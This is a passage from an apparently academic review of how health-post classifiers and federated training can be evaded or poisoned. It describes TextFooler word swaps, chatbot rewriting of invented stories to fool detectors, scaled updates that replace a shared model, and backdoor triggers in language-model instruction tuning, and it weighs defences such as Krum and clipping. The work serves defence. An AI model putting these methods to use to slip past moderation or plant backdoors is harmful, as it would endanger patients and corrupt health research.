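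On video platforms, much of the meaning is outside the text. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, point out that an image, a song and a caption that are each harmless alone can promote an eating disorder together. Some communities also use ordinary words as codes. A platform can't ban these words without blocking innocent posts, and when it bans a term, users invent another. Shaveet and colleagues propose a dataset that clinicians and people with first-hand knowledge of these communities would keep updating together. They are still building the system for this, and their existing dataset covers only one year of TikTok videos. A text classifier trained on old posts and never retrained would miss newer codes and anything in the picture or sound.

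Sellers and bots have a commercial reason to avoid detection, and platforms have less reason to sympathise with them. Sellers of illegal drugs, for example, use everyday words as product names. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) looked for such words by hiding known drug names in forum posts and having a language model predict which other words would fit the gap. They first discarded sentences that gave few clues, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", where almost anything fits. At best, 40–45% of the method's top 20 candidates were real euphemisms, so the list is useful to a moderator who checks it by hand but too inaccurate for automatic removal.

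People who feign illness, by contrast, want a detector to flag them. They might want donations or sympathy, or to make a competitor's drug look dangerous. If researchers collect these false posts as training data, they can also corrupt the next model, which is a form of poisoning.

### Word substitution and rewriting

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler, a program that searches for adversarial examples automatically. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores:

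1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's confidence changes.
2. For the most influential word, it looks up as many as 50 similar words. It keeps those with the same part of speech, provided a second model rates the altered sentence as close in meaning to the original.
3. It swaps in the word that lowers the confidence most, then moves on to the next word until the answer changes.

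TextFooler, which changes words in a text to mislead a classifier, cut BERT's accuracy at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative from 97.0% to 6.6%. Results like this led many researchers to consider text classifiers very fragile. However, TextFooler changed 14% of the words on average, or about 21 in a typical 152-word review, which is not a small change. It also queried the classifier an average of 827 times per review.

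In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers 100 word swaps in context from each of four attacks, including TextFooler, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. The average rating was at least "somewhat agree" for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3–13% of those from the other three attacks.

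Most attacks need several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap was acceptable. If each swap has a 24% chance of being acceptable, an attack with two swaps has a 0.24² ≈ 6% chance of being valid, and one with three has about a 1% chance. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps gives a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% for the weakest method's. Hauser and colleagues therefore concluded that 96–99% of the attacks changed the meaning.

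Jin and colleagues had reported that human judges still classified the altered texts correctly. The two findings are compatible because a swap can change a text's meaning without changing its class. Changing "dreadful nausea" to "nasty indigestion", for example, alters the meaning, but a drug regulator would still want to know about the post. Checking only that the class stays the same is too lenient for some purposes, but requiring every swap to preserve the meaning sets a stricter standard than many evaders need to meet.

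The 96–99% figure is also only an estimate, because multiplying the chances assumes that swaps succeed or fail independently. If some texts have many easily replaced words and others have none, more attacks will be valid than the calculation suggests. Hauser and colleagues expect even fewer valid attacks than they estimated, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. In any case, the estimate applies to programs running unsupervised, whereas a person who alters their own post can reread it to check the changes.

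Language models have made it easier to alter posts to mislead a model, because they can rewrite a whole text fluently. The closest test to feigned illness is *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), which used 243 true stories about people's lives and 262 invented ones. GPT-4-turbo rewrote the invented stories to seem true. The automatic detector's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when the rewriting instructions were tailored to it, and between 63% and 78% when they weren't. Before the attack, the better of two detectors had reached about 80% in cross-validation on other stories from the same collection.

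Knowledge of the target therefore mattered a lot, although the rewriting required only a prompt to a widely available model. The experiments tested lie detection on stories that weren't about illness, so the results may not apply to depression classifiers. Still, GPT-4-turbo is well behind the models available in 2026, so the results probably understate what a determined person could do now. Rewriting can also mislead a classifier by accident, because a chatbot asked to tidy up a post about a bad month may remove the wording that a depression classifier relies on.

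### Tests on health text

Very few researchers have attacked classifiers of health posts directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks in six areas (rumours, satire, clickbait and spam, hate speech, misinformation, and sentiment), but not in health. The nearest evidence comes from Moradi and Samwald (2022), who found that four specialised language models were vulnerable to small, meaning-preserving changes to biomedical and clinical text.

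Two studies from 2024 tested related weaknesses in social media classifiers. Neither involved an attacker who searched for the change to each post most likely to mislead the classifier, so they measure how fragile the classifiers are without such an attack.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) trained two models to detect side effects in tweets. BioRedditBERT had already been trained on medical papers and health-related Reddit posts, while XLM-RoBERTa is a general multilingual model. Their F1 scores for side effects were almost identical (0.698 and 0.700). The researchers then wrote 99 templates with gaps for drugs and symptoms and used them to make 11,265 test posts. The table shows the share that each model classified correctly.

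| Test | Correct answer | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer says they had no side effect | No side effect | 92% | 94% |
| Post denies something else, but the side effect is real | Side effect | 60% | 41% |
| Writer is cheerful about a mild side effect | Side effect | 72% | 68% |
| Symptom began after the drug, with words like "before" or "after" | Side effect | 48% | 25% |
| Symptom began after the drug, with one time expression such as "3 months ago" | Side effect | 90% | 80% |
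| Drug had a welcome extra effect, such as wanted weight loss | No side effect | 7.5% | 5.8% |

Both models labelled 96% of the posts about possibly welcome effects as side effects, whatever the writer thought of them. XLM-RoBERTa recognised 80% of side effects when posts expressed the order of events one way and only 25% when they expressed it another way. These failures don't show up in an ordinary test set because such posts are rare. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, MacPhail and colleagues found eight that expressed the order of events and one each of the other three types. But someone who knows about the weakness can write as many such posts as they like. The exact percentages are less certain because filled-in templates can sound unnatural. The researchers also wrote the templates without misspellings, so the only misspellings in the test posts come from the symptom descriptions, which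 they copied from patients' own reports.

In *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much depression classifiers depend on obvious words. They used posts from r/AnxietyDepression as the depressed class and posts from forums about food, relationships and other subjects as controls. For each training set, they listed ten prominent topic words and their variants, then removed these words from the test posts or replaced each with the word "nothing". The table shows accuracy on the mixed set, which includes all the control forums.

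| Model | Original posts | Words removed | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.9% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| MentalBERT | 96.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Logistic regression | 90.3% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 91.9% | 88.8% | 86.6% |

When the only controls were posts about food, MentalBERT's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.1% after replacement. The two simpler models in the table lost more accuracy than the language models, plausibly because they rely almost entirely on individual words.

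Tang and colleagues also conclude that MentalBERT depends on topic words while BERT captures deeper features of language. Their accuracy figures don't support this. On the set where they report the clearest contrast, removing the words lowered both models' accuracy by 0.6 points, and replacing them lowered BERT's by 0.6 and MentalBERT's by 0.7. They base their conclusion on one change being statistically significant and the other not, although the two changes are nearly the same size.

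The small losses are weak evidence that a model would resist deliberate evasion. The researchers removed the same ten words from every post, whereas TextFooler finds the words that matter most in each one. A post from a cooking forum is also easy to recognise without those ten words. Because the labels come from forum membership, the test measures how well a model recognises forums, not depression.

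### Why federated learning helps the attacker

A platform that trains a classifier centrally can keep the weights secret. Anyone who wants to evade it has to submit posts and see which ones get through, and the platform can limit how many they send or close their account. But in standard federated learning, every participating client receives the model. A drug seller who enrols one phone can try thousands of versions of an advertisement offline without the server operator finding out. With the side-effect detector above, they wouldn't need to experiment, because the weights show that "insomnia" counts for more than the other two words together. For a neural network, the gradient with respect to the input provides similar information.

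Secure aggregation doesn't help, because it hides the updates clients send but not the model they receive. The encrypted system by Kanpak and colleagues would hide the shared final layer, but takes minutes to classify a single text.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks by a current or former client, who prepares altered inputs on their own copy of the model and then uses them against other clients. This takes only one dishonest participant, whereas studies of poisoning often assume the attacker controls 10–25% of the clients.

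If all clients use the same model, an input that misleads the attacker's copy misleads everyone's. With personalised models the copies differ, and the altered input has to transfer from one to another. Xiong and colleagues start from the bound

difference in loss between two models ≤ constant × distance between their weights

and argue that the distance depends mainly on how much the clients' mixes of labels differ. An attacker whose data resemble the victim's therefore has a good chance of success. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't mean that a client with unusual data is safe. In their tests on images, the accuracy of undefended models often fell below 1%. Those figures don't carry over to text, where an attacker can't adjust a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel.

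Former clients remain a problem because the operator of a health project can stop sending them new models but can't take back the old one. Retraining probably offers limited protection, since posts altered to mislead the old model can also mislead a newer one, just as they can mislead a personalised one.

### Training on altered posts

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered examples as well as ordinary ones. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, uses the standard objective, which has two parts:

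choose the weights that minimise the average of [the highest loss that any allowed change to the example can cause]

The inner part searches for the most harmful change, and the outer part trains the model to give the right answer despite that change. The model becomes resistant only to the kinds of change that the search allows.

This can reduce accuracy on ordinary posts, as the side-effect detector shows. If an attacker can misspell any one word, giving all three words a weight of 1.0 and keeping the bias at −1.5 makes the detector more resistant. The full post still scores 1.5, and with any one word misspelt it scores 0.5, a probability of 0.62, so the detector still flags it. But the detector now also gives "this med tastes awful" a score of 0.5 and flags it as a side effect, whereas the original detector gave it a probability of 0.38. With "insomnia" misspelt, the detector recognises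 the same two words in both posts, so it has to flag both or neither.

For neural networks, searching through every possible respelling would take far too long. Researchers usually change the embeddings instead of the words. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

change = s × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings)

The attack changes each number in the embedding by a small amount s, in whichever direction raises the loss. The altered embedding usually falls between those of real words, so a model that resists such changes may not handle typos or synonyms.

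Khan, Siddiqui and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Health Mentioning Classification of Tweets using Contrastive Adversarial Training*, applied this method to 15,742 tweets that mention one of ten diseases. They trained models to tell real health mentions from figurative and other uses, with the loss

(1 − λ)/2 × (loss on original + loss on altered version) + λ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss, weighted by λ, pulls the model's representations of the two versions of a tweet together and pushes those of different tweets apart. The printed formula for the alteration has a minus sign, which is probably a misprint because it would make the examples easier instead of harder. The F1 score rose by 1.0 point for a large version of BERT and by 0.6 for a large version of RoBERTa. Without the contrastive loss, the gains were about 0.7 and 0.4.

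Khan and colleagues used adversarial training to raise accuracy on normal tweets, but didn't test the models against an attack. Their results suggest that mild adversarial training doesn't have to harm a health classifier, but they don't show whether it makes the classifier harder to evade.

Hauser and colleagues tested a defence against attacks on news and Yelp review classifiers. During training, they added copies of each text with important words replaced by loosely similar ones. At test time, the classifier processed eight randomly altered versions of each text and combined the answers. On news, the TextFooler attack's success rate fell from 85% to 52% with the extra training and to 4% with both steps, while accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than a percentage point.

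The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers gave the defence the same word-similarity threshold as the attack. The defence also takes eight times as much computing to classify a text, which is a burden on a phone. Replacing words at random is riskier with health posts, because the words listed as most similar to a drug's name may be other drugs.

Spelling normalisation is simpler. A program corrects the text before the classifier processes it, so that "insomina" becomes "insomnia" and the probability returns to 0.82. This works for typos and some deliberate respellings, but not for ordinary words with a coded meaning. It can also turn a rare drug name into a common word. A related method maps groups of synonyms to the same embedding, and Hauser and colleagues say it works well but makes the model less expressive. Spelling can also carry information. On Instagram, the posts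 under respelt tags mentioned self-harm more often, so a classifier should probably receive both the original and the corrected text.

### Adversarial training across clients

In the federated version, each client makes altered versions of its own data and trains on them, and the server averages the results as usual. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, made the first known attempt. Each client adds up two gradients for every batch of N examples:

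gradient on K altered examples + gradient on the other N − K originals

The first experiment used 51 clients that had equal amounts of image data and all took part in every round. Accuracy under attack was lower than with central adversarial training, falling from 92.8% to 90.9% on handwritten digits, from 80.4% to 69.4% on pictures of clothing, and from 38.6% to 35.6% on small colour photographs.

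A more realistic test used handwritten characters from 3,500 users, with three users per round. Training failed when clients altered half or all of the examples from the start. It succeeded when they altered only 10% for the first 200 rounds and a larger share for the remaining 2,300.

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no altered images | 82.6% | 0.0% |
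| Federated, 50% altered after round 200 | 74.8% | 27.7% |
| Federated, 80% altered after round 200 | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Central, with altered images | 82.1% | 37.2% |

When 80% of the training images were altered, federated training lowered accuracy on normal images by ten points, and the model still failed on two-thirds of the attacked images. Central training lost almost no accuracy on normal images, although part of the difference may come from using another optimizer. A more persistent attack lowered the accuracy of all the adversarially trained models by a further 10–20%. Zizzo and colleagues note that a federated project can't always search carefully for settings like these, because nobody has access to all the data.

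Altering examples in many steps also takes a lot of computation. The researchers used up to 40 steps per image, and each step takes about as much work as ordinary training on that image. At 40 steps, with 80% of examples altered, training takes roughly 1 + 0.8 × 40 = 33 times as long. On the two phones in FedTherapist, one pass of LoRA training would take about 8 and 21 minutes instead of 14 and 39 seconds. *SAFE* uses the one-step method to spare clients this work, and at the same share of altered examples that would less than double the time. Khan and colleagues note that the multi-step method is more effective, so the one-step method gives less protection.

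*Lorica* (2025) combines federated adversarial training with LoRA-type adapters. As in ordinary training, adapters shrink the updates much more than they reduce the computing. *DART* (2025) moves the extra training to the server, where it doesn't need the clients' data and adds no work for the clients. But it is designed to resist common corruptions of the input, and the closest equivalent in posts would be accidental typos, not deliberate evasion.

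Differences between clients make this harder. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) cites earlier work that found that searching for the most harmful changes increases the differences between clients' models. In *RobQFL* (2025), a simulation with small images and a partly quantum model, one measure of robustness fell by 49% when each client had only a few of the labels.

A design with one user per phone would be an extreme case of this. The local model can already fit its data by giving every post the owner's label, and altering a post doesn't change that answer, so the model may learn very little from the altered posts. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which every client also receives part of a shared dataset with equal numbers of examples from each class. For a depression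 classifier, that would mean sending some people's labelled posts to everyone else's phones, unless the developers used synthetic posts or posts donated for that purpose.

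## False data and altered updates during training

Poisoning corrupts a model during training, whereas evasion changes only the post. Federated projects are vulnerable to poisoning because the server never sees the data used to produce an update. In data poisoning, a participant runs the normal training program on false data. In model poisoning, the participant bypasses the program and sends an altered update. The attacker may want to make the model less accurate for everyone or to add a backdoor, which causes a wrong answer only when a post contains a chosen trigger.

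| | General damage | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Healthy people claim to be depressed, and depressed people claim to be healthy | Several accounts labelled "healthy" keep using one unusual phrase, so the model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of health |
| Altered updates | A phone sends the opposite of its real update | A phone sends an update that moves the shared model towards a version with the backdoor |

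A backdoor is harder to notice because accuracy on ordinary posts stays about the same. The trigger can also be a phrase that people already use. The attacker then doesn't have to alter any posts later, and the people who write the phrase don't know that it affects the classifier's output.

### Fake accounts and labels nobody can check

On many platforms, opening another account costs almost nothing. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. If a health study lets anyone with an account enrol, one person can join many times. Requiring a separate phone for each participant adds only about $25 per fake participant, based on Shejwalkar and colleagues' price for a basic phone. In a study with about 4,000 training users, the number Abdelkadir and colleagues had for depression,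 controlling 1% of participants would take 40 phones, or about $1,000.

A clinic can check a diagnosis against its records, but a study that runs on people's phones usually has to trust a questionnaire or a self-reported diagnosis, and anyone can fake either. FedTherapist removed participants with suspicious data, but its researchers could look at the data first.

The server can't recognise a false label from the update either. If a healthy participant claims to be depressed, the phone calculates a normal update for a depressed user. Someone who plays down their symptoms out of embarrassment has the same effect on the model as someone who lies to sabotage it.

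### Why plain averaging is fragile

Altered updates give a single participant far more power. With 100 equally weighted clients, the server adds one hundredth of each update to the shared model, so a client can get any change it wants by sending 100 times that change:

new weight = old weight + (100 × wanted change + sum of the other 99 updates) / 100

In the previous section's side-effect detector, the word "insomnia" has a weight of 2.0. If one client sends −200 for that weight and the other updates roughly cancel, the weight drops to zero and the word no longer affects the detector's output. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this model replacement. It works best late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a client that knows the other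 updates can make a weighted average equal any value it chooses.

Weighting clients by their number of posts adds another weakness, because the server has to rely on the number each client reports. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana had 100 of the 1,000 posts. If her phone reported 100,000, it would get 99% of the weight.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on a next-word predictor trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The backdoor made the model finish a certain phrase with a chosen word, such as "Jeep" after "like driving". One dishonest client in one round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without lowering the model's normal accuracy. Updates from honest clients gradually removed the backdoor, but even this fairly weak example lasted more than 20 rounds.

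By altering updates, attackers who controlled 8 of 80,000 participants could keep a backdoor at 50% accuracy on average. With false data alone, they needed 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section. Either way, using only false data required at least 50 times as many participants.

### Clipping, median, trimmed mean and Krum

The clipping used in differential privacy also limits the damage an update can do. With a clipping bound of C, one client among 100 can move the average by at most C/100 in a round. If C = 1, a client that wants to erase "insomnia" can lower the weight of that word by at most 0.01 per round, so it would need 200 rounds even if no other client pushed the weight back up. But k dishonest clients can together move the average by up to k × C/100 per round, so clipping slows an attack without stopping it.

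Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. Suppose five clients send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and −20 for the same weight. The updates from the four honest clients average 0.275.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the five numbers and divides by five | −3.78 |
| Clipping, C = 0.5 | Shrinks −20 to −0.5, then takes the mean | 0.12 |
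| Median | Sorts the numbers and takes the middle one | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then takes the mean of the rest | 0.2 |
| Krum | Picks the number closest to its neighbours | 0.2 |

In a real model, the median and trimmed mean work on each weight separately, so the result can combine numbers from many clients. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) calls these versions coordinate-wise.

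Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. The server has to assume a number of dishonest clients, f, among the n clients in the round:

1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest distances to other updates. This is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

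With f = 1 in the example, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The update 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, 0.5 scores 0.13, and −20 scores more than 800. Krum ignores the largest distances because two dishonest clients could otherwise cooperate. One could send an extreme update to move the average of all the updates far away, and the other could send that average, which would then get the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, picks several updates this way and averages them.

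The last column of the next table shows the classification accuracy with each rule when nobody attacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this on small photographs, using 1,000 clients with different mixes of labels.

| Rule | Dishonest clients it tolerates in a round | What it assumes about honest clients | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | Nothing, if all are honest | 86.6% |
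| Clipping | No fixed limit; the harm grows with their number | Useful updates are rarely much longer than C | 86.6% |
| Median | Fewer than half | Their values for each weight are close together and not lopsided | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | As many as the server drops from each end, fewer than half | As for the median | 86.6% |
| Krum | Fewer than half, at most 48 of 100 | Their updates vary only slightly around the same average | 46.9% |

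Krum loses so much accuracy because it throws away all but one update. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%.

These limits apply to each round, not to the project as a whole. With ten clients per round, Krum can tolerate three dishonest ones. If the server picks those ten from a large population in which 10% are dishonest, about one round in 80 will include four or more.

The median can move a model weight the wrong way even when most clients are honest. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the opposite direction from the honest average. This can only happen because the honest clients send different values.

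*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) makes this more precise. For the trimmed mean, the error grows roughly in proportion to

(share of dishonest clients) / √(examples per client) + 1 / √(examples on all clients)

Adding clients shrinks the second term but not the first. All else being equal, the first term is ten times as large for phones with 40 posts each as for clinics with 4,000. The result also depends on honest clients' gradients having limited variance and skew, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

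Krum's original proof relies on even stronger assumptions. It requires honest updates to come from the same distribution and typically differ from their average by only a small fraction of that average's length. With 100 clients and f = 10, this fraction is about 1/21 according to the formula by Blanchard and colleagues. If each client is one user, depressed users and controls push the model in nearly opposite directions, so their updates differ from the average by more than its length and the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

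*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly changed version of Krum that allows for more disagreement:

squared error ≤ 6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f)) × variance among honest updates

With 100 clients, the variance is multiplied by 6.75 if 10 clients are dishonest, by 33 if 45 are, and by 153 if 49 are. Krum can therefore make large errors well before dishonest clients reach a majority, especially if honest clients differ a lot from one another.

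An attacker who knows the rule can also design updates to pass it. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one of ten clients was dishonest, and Krum selected that client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack stronger.

### General damage from a few clients

Many studies of general damage assume that attackers control 20–50% of the clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control 0.1% of clients when they supply false data and 0.01% when they alter updates. The second share is lower because altering updates requires breaking into the training software on each phone. They simulated attacks with these shares on three kinds of data, with 25 or 50 clients per round. The table shows accuracy with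 plain averaging.

| Data | Clients | No attack | False data, 0.1% | Altered updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(For handwriting, a later part of the paper instead reports a loss of about five points from false data and two from altered updates.)

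The researchers conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the last column is weak evidence for this. They measured the highest accuracy the model reached at any point, and their attack on plain averaging ruins the model only once the server picks a dishonest client. In the handwriting test, 0.01% is about three clients, and the server has roughly a 90% chance of picking at least one of them during 500 rounds. The 73.4% may therefore mostly reflect the model's accuracy before the attack. In the other two tests, 0.01% is less than one client, which makes the results hard to interpret.

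The evidence for simple defences is better. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one point at the shares of dishonest clients in the table, and by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of clients were dishonest. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Clipping takes about as little computation as plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates.

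Limiting how much data each client can contribute was also effective against false data. For handwriting and photographs, false data did negligible harm when up to 1% of clients were dishonest, even when each had 1,000 times as much data as an average honest client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 institutions that train on data from their users, some of whom supply false data. The false data had no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test institutions that alter their own updates, because they consider this unlikely among banks or hospitals that have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally.

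### Backdoors when clients differ

All of these attacks aimed at general damage rather than at planting backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves point out that simply flipping labels can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, tested a backdoor attack called CollaPois. The dishonest clients agree on one backdoored model beforehand, and each sends an update that points towards it. These updates can be of normal length, so clipping does little against them. In the tests, 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of clients were dishonest, and the server picked 1% of all clients per round. One dataset had about a million tweets labelled by sentiment and spread over 5,600 simulated clients, and the other had handwritten characters from 3,400 clients.

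The attack relies on honest clients pulling in different directions. Suppose all updates are equally long, and each honest update is at an angle β from the direction exactly opposite to the attackers'. An honest update then cancels only cos β of an attacker's update. The attackers win the round if their share of its clients is above

cos β / (1 + cos β)

The required share is 50% if the honest clients push directly against the attack (β = 0°), 33% at 60°, 15% at 80° and zero at 90°. Differences between clients therefore do help the attacker. However, the paper's formula replaces cos β with the approximation 1 − β²/2, which is poor at large angles. At 80° it gives a required share of about 2.5% instead of 15%, which makes the attack look easier than it is.

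With 1% dishonest clients and no defence, the backdoor's average success rate was 83.3% when clients had extremely different mixes of labels and 79.9% when the mixes were nearly equal. Lai and colleagues emphasise that non-IID data increase the risk, but the increase in this comparison was only 3.4 percentage points. Most of the attack's success must come from something else, such as the attackers persistently pulling towards the same model.

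The success rates are also somewhat inflated because the printed formula counts every test text that contains the trigger and gets the attacker's chosen label, even when that label is correct. If half the tweets already have that label, a model without a backdoor would score about 50%.

None of the defences worked well overall:

- Clipping with added noise left success rates as high as 91.6%.
- Training with differential privacy left them as high as 89.0%.
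- Krum reduced the backdoor's success, but lowered normal accuracy by about 25% on average.
- A rule that reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction lowered normal accuracy by about 62%.

When 0.5% of clients were dishonest, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time for 15% of the honest clients. When 0.1% were dishonest, it worked about 75% of the time for the most affected quarter. These figures are a poor guide to the typical client because they cover only the worst-hit clients, whom the researchers selected partly by how well the attack worked on them. Clients were most at risk when their mix of labels resembled the attackers'.

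Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested six older backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. In their simulation, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were dishonest, and these clients could not scale up their updates. Random selection alone makes many published attacks implausible, since a particular client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. Several attacks became weak or unstable on tables of data, but several still had high success rates on film reviews and news articles.

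These tests used plain averaging without a defence, as many real systems would. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, and only three listed any robust aggregation rule.

### How well these tests fit health studies

The 2025–2026 literature seems to contain no poisoning experiments on health-related posts. The closest match is the set of tweets used by Lai and colleagues, but these are labeled for sentiment. More generally, *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored. Recent medical experiments have used images. In *Secure yet fragile*, a backdoor in federated medical image classifiers had a success rate of up to 100%. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* added noise to one client's MRI and CT scans.

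Shejwalkar and colleagues make assumptions that are too optimistic for a study that enrols users' phones through a social platform. They assume that the operator already keeps fake accounts out and that there are too many clients for an attacker to control a meaningful share. In a study with 4,000 users, a single dishonest participant is already 0.025% of the clients, more than twice the share they consider realistic for altered updates. Four accounts make up 0.1%, and 20 make up the 0.5% used in the CollaPois tests. Each phone would also hold posts with only one label, so the clients would differ from one another about as much as in the most extreme of those tests.

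An attack is likely only if somebody has a reason to spend weeks on it. Sabotaging a university's depression study has little obvious reward. A drug manufacturer might gain much more by hiding a side effect, as might a seller of illegal drugs by getting advertisements past a platform's filter.

Checking participants at enrolment probably helps more than a sophisticated aggregation rule. For example, a clinic could give each patient a single-use code, which would also provide a better label than a questionnaire. Clipping updates and limiting the number of posts per client are easy to add and should prevent most general damage, though not a slow backdoor attack.

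The assumptions about institutions fit a group of clinics much better, since the partners know each other and sign contracts. But the aggregation rules offer little protection when the group is small. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one dishonest client, and in a group of three clinics, a single dishonest clinic is a third of the total. A small group therefore depends mainly on its contracts and on each clinic's own security.

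### Poisoned posts in honest clients' data

Research groups that collect public posts can poison a model without knowing it. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied attackers who never join the training but publish false examples where honest clients are likely to collect them. They simulated ten clients with similar data training LoRA adapters for two language models to answer trivia questions. The backdoor trigger was either a few meaningless letters or the ordinary word "Firstly".

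When 10% of all training examples were false and every client had some, the backdoor worked 93–99.5% of the time. With only 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time. Success also depended heavily on how many clients had false examples. At the same 10% rate, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten had them, but more than 60% of the time when four in ten did.

The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but its results are more mixed. Krum and one other defence kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had false examples. Both defences failed when most clients had them, because poisoned updates were then the norm. Krum's good results also come from clients with similar data, which suit it best.

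When clients train on collections of health posts, more than half of them could easily hold false data. If someone opened a few dozen accounts that each stated a depression diagnosis and repeated an unusual phrase, every research group that searched the platform for stated diagnoses would find the same accounts. Nearly all the clients would then hold the false examples.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes that honest clients filter their own data before training by checking gradients, which tend to differ between false and real examples. Research groups can also compare their lists of accounts and read posts that share odd phrases, which nobody can do when the posts are spread over thousands of private phones.

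## Where privacy and resistance to manipulation conflict

Secure aggregation prevents a server operator from inspecting individual updates, which the operator needs to do to reject suspicious ones. Other pairs of protections interfere with each other less obviously, and this often harms people who have unusual symptoms or use less common languages.

### Checking updates that the server can't read

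The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates even a simple limit on the length of an update. Each client can clip its own update, but a dishonest client can skip that step undetected. Most projects don't face this problem yet, because they don't use robust rules. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), plain averaging is the only aggregation rule in practical use.

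One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client prove a statement about a secret number without revealing the number. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added such proofs to secure aggregation:

1. The client sends a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't read the number and the client can't change it later.
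2. The client proves that each number is small.
3. It proves that the squares of all the numbers add up to less than the square of the agreed bound.
4. The server checks the proofs, adds up the commitments without opening them, and recovers only the total.

Step 2 is necessary because the arithmetic wraps around, as it does with masks. If it wraps at 100, an update of (10, 0) has a squared length of 100, which becomes 0, so a very long update could pass as a short one. Proving that every number is small takes most of the computing time.

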